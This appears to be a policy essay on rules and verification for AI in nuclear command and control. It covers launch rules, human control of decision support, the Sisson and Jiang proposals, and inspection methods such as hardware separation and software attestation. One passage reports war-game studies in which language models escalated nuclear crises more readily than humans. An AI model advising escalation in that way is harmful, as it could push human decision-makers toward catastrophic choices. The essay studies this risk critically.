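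Viet's drafts also included a procedure that governments could have used to ask about automated nuclear command. The version of 21 May would have set aside one session at each Review Conference for each nuclear-weapon state to discuss its national report. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs would have collected questions from other governments beforehand. Any party could then have asked Russia whether an officer still has to act before Perimeter's rockets launch, or asked the United States who checks threat assessments produced by software. Neither state would have had to reveal secrets, but refusing to answer in front of the other parties would have been awkward.

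The last draft moved these sessions from the plenary to private settings, according to Rauf. After the conference failed to adopt the document, the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal, Russia and China opposed it, and Viet found no consensus. The next Review Conference will be in 2031.

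## Proposals for a rule on nuclear command automation and ways to check it

On 19 November 2026, six months after the NPT conference failed, the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin, released a joint declaration in Shenzhen, China. The full text, in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons. In the two sentences on nuclear weapons, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

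The declaration does not mention AI, command systems or human control, and it sets no date for the dialogue. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration's goals were not ambitious and that nobody would have to comply. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good, but the newspaper does not report him linking this to nuclear weapons. Portal Obronny's Polish analysis *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* adds that China accepted no separate commitment on AI in systems linked to nuclear use. It also reports that Putin offered to keep observing New START's central limits while negotiators worked on a replacement, and that Trump refused.

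"Reducing nuclear risks" is broad enough to include command systems if one of the three wants to raise them. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests more modest first steps, such as a three-way agreement to announce missile launches and a Chinese counterpart to the American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Neither step concerns AI, but a Chinese centre would help with any later rule on automation. On 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to assure the Kremlin that the American defensive posture was not aimed at Russia. If a government's software did something alarming, that government would need a similar link to Beijing.

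Russia has argued that the five nuclear-weapon states should first discuss AI in nuclear command among themselves, and the five already have a forum for such talks. In April 2026 the head of Russia's delegation to the NPT conference said that experts from the five planned to meet in New York but had not finished arranging the meeting, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Five Nuclear Powers May Hold Expert Meeting in NYC During 2026 NPT*, 2026). On 1 November the Arms Control Association reported that the nuclear-weapon states were consulting while Trump talked of denuclearization. Portal Obronny cites Daryl Kimball's judgement that five-power talks since 2010 have brought no measurable results in arms control. In January 2022 the five also issued the same sentence about nuclear war that three of them later repeated in the Shenzhen declaration.

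When Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026, they also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a link for reporting incidents. The Chinese account added that AI "must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. It notes that they include no enforcement or verification and are not arms control.

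### Three possible rules

If any of these talks turned to nuclear command, governments could forbid a machine to start a nuclear launch. A stricter rule would also require human control over decision support. A different rule would forbid autonomous attacks on another state's NC3 without restricting how a state runs its own. The table applies each rule to five cases.

| Case | No launch by a machine | Human control of decision support too | No autonomous attack on NC3 |
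|---|---|---|---|
| A program fires missiles when sensors report an attack | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered |
| A president orders a launch on an assessment that no officer has checked | Allowed | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Software ranks strike options and officers review them | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |
| An AI system breaks into a rival's warning network without an order | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden |
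| An officer orders the same break-in | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed |

A rule covering only the launch decision is the easiest to agree on, since few governments want a machine to make it. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he proposed such an American promise in 2021, Defense Department officials found it "weird" and asked why anyone would let AI decide. But the rule would have to specify that a human decides at the time of launch. Otherwise it would leave the same loophole for a fully automatic Perimeter as the US-China formula does.

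The main objection is that a launch rule leaves out everything that shapes the order. Kimball warned in remarks for the Arms Control Association that speed may weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. Software that helped planners write the president's options in advance could therefore influence a launch even if it was not running that day.

Simulations weakly support this objection. Researchers at King's College London and elsewhere have put language models through imaginary nuclear crises, and ChinaTalk describes AI systems in war games as "more trigger-happy than humans". If a model with that tendency ranked a president's options, a launch rule would not address the problem, because the president would still give the order. But playing a head of state in a game is very different from merging radar tracks or keeping a target list current. How readily a model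 escalates may also depend on how the researchers described the crisis and which moves they offered. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out the lack of data on nuclear war. This limits the games too, since nobody can compare a model's moves with what leaders did in a real nuclear war.

The article predicts that political leaders will keep deciding on nuclear use whatever happens to technology or law. If that is right, and it may well be, a launch rule is not enough, because it would forbid something that was not going to happen and leave the danger of a leader deciding on bad advice. The games are at least a good reason to test advisory software for a bias towards escalation before it is installed in a command post, though they cannot show how much of that bias sceptical officers would fail to catch.

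### Defining human control over advice

A rule on decision support would cover this danger, but it is much harder to write. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that national positions are unclear and that states share no definitions of "human-in-the-loop", "human control" or "meaningful human control". Assessment is also a problem within governments. Participants in a workshop described in FAS's *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) knew of no process or metrics for assessing a proposal to put more AI into NC3. Without a way to assess its own systems, a government can hardly assure a rival that they comply with a rule.

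The November 2026 issue of *Arms Control Today* has two feature articles on this subject. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if "cooperative security agreements" turn the principle into operational safeguards. The other article covers how to reduce the risks of integrating AI into nuclear operations. In his September editorial for the Arms Control Association, Kimball proposed that the nuclear powers hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. He also proposed that military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and that independent auditors check their practices.

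An American distinction could help define the scope of such a rule. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* separates nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from the wider system, called NC3. A launch rule protects NC2, but a rule on decision support has to extend to NC3, where a ban on all AI would also remove software that catches false alarms. The rule would therefore have to list specific tasks. It could, for example, require that an officer see the sensor data behind any computer assessment of an attack and have authority to reject the assessment, and that the president be told when officers and software disagree. These examples are specific enough for a military to train people on, unlike a general requirement for "human involvement."

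Not everyone thinks more restrictions are needed. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues for using AI in some nuclear tasks and notes that many experts who fear its destabilizing effects also recognize stabilizing ones. A rule that lists the tasks a state may not automate can accommodate this view better than a general demand for human control, because it leaves the state free to automate everything else.

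Another way to avoid defining human control would be to regulate the result. A second commentary in War on the Rocks proposes a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch, which every state would have to meet however it divided the work between people and machines. This limit would also cover human mistakes, but it would be hard to show that a state meets it. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, *n* years without an accident show with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly probability is below about 3/*n*. If the limit were one chance in 10,000 per year, a state would need about 30,000 years without an accident to demonstrate that it met the limit. It would have to rely on engineering estimates instead, and its rival would have to believe them.

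Such a number could still be useful within a government, because engineers would have to estimate how often a new program will produce a false warning and how often officers will fail to notice, and consider both failures together. It would be close to meaningless as an international limit, because each state would calculate its own score from secret data.

### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals in September 2026 that focus on attacks on the other side's systems. Both belong to a US-China dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes what each proposes.

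Sisson argues that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might have only minutes to decide whether the rival government had ordered the attack. Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", a military hotline for AI incidents, and protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

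The rule against autonomous attacks would fill a gap. The US-Soviet agreement of 1989 on dangerous military activities covers only peacetime encounters between nearby forces, and it does not bind China. The new rule would also apply to a form of automation that is developing quickly outside nuclear command. A military that would never consider letting software launch a missile might still let it respond on its own to a computer network intrusion. Jiang worries that the other side would see that response as an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

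However, a rule limited to autonomous attacks would still let a general order a cyberattack on a rival's warning satellites, which would give the rival just as much reason to fear a nuclear strike. The victim also could not easily tell whether a person had approved the attack, since malicious code looks much the same either way. A ban on all peacetime cyberattacks against NC3 would be simpler because the victim would only have to establish who attacked, which is difficult enough. Governments may resist a full ban because many NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so it would protect networks that governments want to be able to attack in a conventional war. Sisson's version might be a reasonable start because it would restrict them less.

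In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the same sentence on human control. Jiang wants a shared definition to prevent the two governments from using identical words to justify different degrees of automation. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on the American side, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the sentence an agreement, although it showed that both countries shared an intent.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing US-China crisis hotline, and the same doubts apply to a new one. In February 2023, Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the balloon that had crossed the United States. Freeman explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. An AI incident that unfolds in minutes would be over by then. A hotline could still be useful for sending information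 that needs no reply, such as "That was our software and we have shut it down."

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals. In China, AI is a formal responsibility of the foreign ministry's arms control department, while in the US several agencies share the subject. Both governments remain wary of anything that might slow their own technology.

### Why software is harder to inspect than a missile

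Two days before the summit, Kimball told the Russian state agency TASS what the leaders might agree on. *Russian, Chinese, US leaders could agree on new nuclear arms limitation measures* reports his suggestion that all five nuclear-weapon states freeze their strategic launchers. By his count, Russia and the United States have fewer than 800 each, China about 550, and Britain and France 96 together. He also suggests a binding declaration on human control, with technical talks on good practice. He says states could confidently verify the freeze by national means of intelligence, but makes no such claim for the declaration.

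The reason is partly that missiles are large, but timing matters more. Suppose a state has 100 missiles and has secretly put an extra warhead on five. If inspectors open ten at random, the yearly limit for New START's inspections of deployed weapons, they have a 42 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. Over three years, the chance rises to about 80 percent if the state keeps cheating. Small samples are enough to deter because a violation meant to be useful in a war has to exist before the war starts, since loading warheads onto submarine missiles takes months.

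A state could comply with a launch rule through 30 years of inspections, then load different software at the start of a crisis. The inspections would have been accurate, but a rival could not use them to tell whether the state was still complying during the crisis.

Secrecy is the other difficulty. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) includes the difficulty of verifying international limits on AI among its five principles, and recommends that states manage the risks through self-imposed limits. China's objection goes beyond software. According to Portal Obronny, a country with about 600 warheads that promises not to strike first needs its forces to survive an attack, so it sees openness as giving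 away targeting data. That would make even a modest request about command posts hard to accept.

### Five ways to provide evidence

Proof of human control is therefore unattainable, but governments may be able to offer weaker evidence. The least intrusive kind is published doctrine. A government could state which officers assess a warning, what they must check, who can overrule the software and what happens when it fails, without revealing locations, codes or frequencies. The doctrine would be stronger evidence if more people had to act on it. A procedure taught to hundreds of officers is harder to abandon secretly than a one-sentence policy, because someone might notice, complain or leak. Critics at home could also hold a government to its own text. These pressures are weaker in a closed political system, so a document from Moscow would reassure Washington less than the same document from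 Washington would reassure Moscow.

A government could add the results of an internal review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for AI-informed fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state, in which each state looks for ways its own system could fail and fixes them. Rivals would benefit from the repairs even if they never saw the findings, and they would need to trust only that the state would act in its own interest.

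Demonstrations of procedure would go further. Foreign officers could watch an exercise in which the hosts feed a false attack into a warning system, as happened by mistake at NORAD in 1979, and the crew has to discover the error. The visitors would learn that the procedure exists and that people can carry it out in the time available, but not whether the real command post works the same way. The hosts could use a mock-up with invented data to protect their equipment, but some secrets would still be hard to hide, such as how many sensors must agree before officers believe a warning. An attacker who knew that threshold could try to stay below it.

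Physically separating warning and launch systems is more promising because it relies on hardware. If no cable or radio link runs from the warning computers to the launch circuits, the warning software cannot trigger a launch, whichever version the operators have loaded. Where data has to pass, engineers can use a one-way link that physically cannot carry a signal back. At the launch end, a simple switch could require two people to turn keys. An inspector can understand a switch far more easily than a million lines of code, and replacing a switch takes longer than loading new software.

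An inspector would still have to look for routes around the switch and could never be sure of finding them all. A motor could also turn the key. A proper search would require access to wiring diagrams and command posts, which an attacker would want too. The two sides might reduce the problem by inspecting only the switches. They could agree on a common design, then let the visitors choose a few installed units at random and take them apart elsewhere. This would show that the sampled switches have to be operated by hand, and would reveal little beyond their number and perhaps their location. It would not address decision support, since a president could still receive bad advice even if the systems were perfectly separated.

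Technical attestation tries to solve the problem of changing software. It relies on a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone alters the file, the number changes, and in practice nobody can build a different file with the same number. The procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. Both sides agree on the hash of an approved program.
2. A security chip in the command computer calculates the hash of the program each time it starts.
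3. The inspecting side sends a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number together with a secret key. The random number prevents the owner from sending an old answer again.
5. The inspecting side checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one.

If both sides trust the chip, this shows that a particular computer loaded a particular program, but not that the computer controls any missiles or that the state has no other computer that does. Someone the rival trusts must also have examined the program, or the hash only identifies an unknown file. Even a thorough examination of a machine-learning model leaves doubt, because an unchanged model can still respond badly to data that nobody tried.

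The owner would also worry that a foreign chip might be used to spy on the computer, while the inspecting side would worry that a domestic one might give false reports. The hash would reveal almost nothing to an outsider, but a spy who had stolen a copy of the program could use it to confirm that the copy was current. Frequent changes in the hash would also show when the system was being repaired. A continuous attestation link would give attackers a new way into the state's most sensitive network. Attestation could perhaps support an agreement about a small device such as the two-key switch, but it is not realistic for a whole command system.

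### Why a government might automate, or pretend to

How much verification matters depends on why a government would break the rule. The usual motive is fear of losing its leaders in a first strike and being unable to retaliate. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a "dead hand" system for this reason. ChinaTalk advertises the view that Russia needs an automated chain of command for the same reason, but the United States doesn't.

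Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe a more aggressive motive for automation. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal and would break a strong norm against nuclear use. If a machine will carry out the threat, it no longer depends on the leader's willingness to act when the time comes. The leader can't back down, so the target has to decide whether to risk it.

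A survey experiment tested this on members of the British parliament and the general public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries such as the United Kingdom with a nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. They found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia used automation to implement it than when it did not.

This is evidence about the targets of a threat, not about leaders who might make one. The politicians were answering a survey and faced no consequences for giving in. A real prime minister would have intelligence reports, allies and perhaps weeks to find out whether the system existed. The result also comes from one country and one scenario. Including politicians was still useful because they might have been expected to see through a threat that alarmed the public. The finding gives a government some reason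 to think automated threats could work.

It also gives a government a reason to bluff. The participants were impressed by a statement in a scenario, so a leader might hope for the same effect by announcing an automatic system and never building one. Bluffing would be much safer for him than building the system, because he could still back down, but he would have to persuade the target, which would want evidence. This makes the methods for checking human control dangerous, because a demonstration or an attested program could equally well prove that a machine was in charge. A state that developed convincing ways to show what its launch software does would have made automated threats more credible, including its own.

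### A rule without verification

Governments cannot check most of what a rule would require, so they have to decide whether an unverified rule is worth having. The usual objection in arms control is that a state that complies gives something up and may relax its guard while another state cheats. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The European Council on Foreign Relations warns that even a voluntary cap on launchers, which satellites could largely monitor, might become unstable without formal verification. It also notes that critics call China's proposal for a mutual no-first-use pledge unenforceable. A promise about command software is harder to check than a launcher cap or a no-first-use pledge because the software is secret.

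But this case assumes that a state loses by keeping a promise its rival breaks, which is true of warheads and biological weapons but much less obviously true of automatic launch. If Russia secretly let a program fire its missiles, the United States would be in greater danger, but it would not become safer by doing the same, because a second automatic system would add another chance of accidental war. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike has good reason to keep people in its launch decision whatever its rival does. Self-imposed limits therefore make sense for such a country, and it would give up almost nothing by accepting an unverified rule.

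The rule would be most useful against the coercive threats that Schwartz and Horowitz describe, because those threats have to be public. A leader who wants to frighten NATO with an automatic launch system must announce it, and he would then be admitting, or claiming, that he had broken the agreement. Other governments could respond to the announcement without an inspection, and China might find it harder to stay neutral if it had signed the same text. The rule would be least useful against a state that automates in secret because it fears for its leaders. That motive does not depend on its rival's conduct, and an unverified promise would not remove it or reveal the violation.

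Decision support is different because a government does lose something by holding back alone. If it believes its rival can assess an attack in two minutes, it will feel pressure to match that speed. An unverified promise to let officers check every assessment would probably erode in a long competition, especially if nobody had defined what checking means. Published procedures and exercises with observers would slow this but not prevent it. Lower alert levels and launch notices would help more, and the other side can see at least some of them.

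These differences favour agreeing on launch first, without waiting for verification. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call China's statement of November 2024 "a valuable first step" and say that much remains to be done. The next step could be a text that includes Russia and states that a person must decide at the time of launch. Like the 1994 detargeting pledge, it could not be verified, and governments should say so when they sign it. They should also continue the work on warning and advice, where an error is more likely to begin and a pledge without verification would achieve the least.
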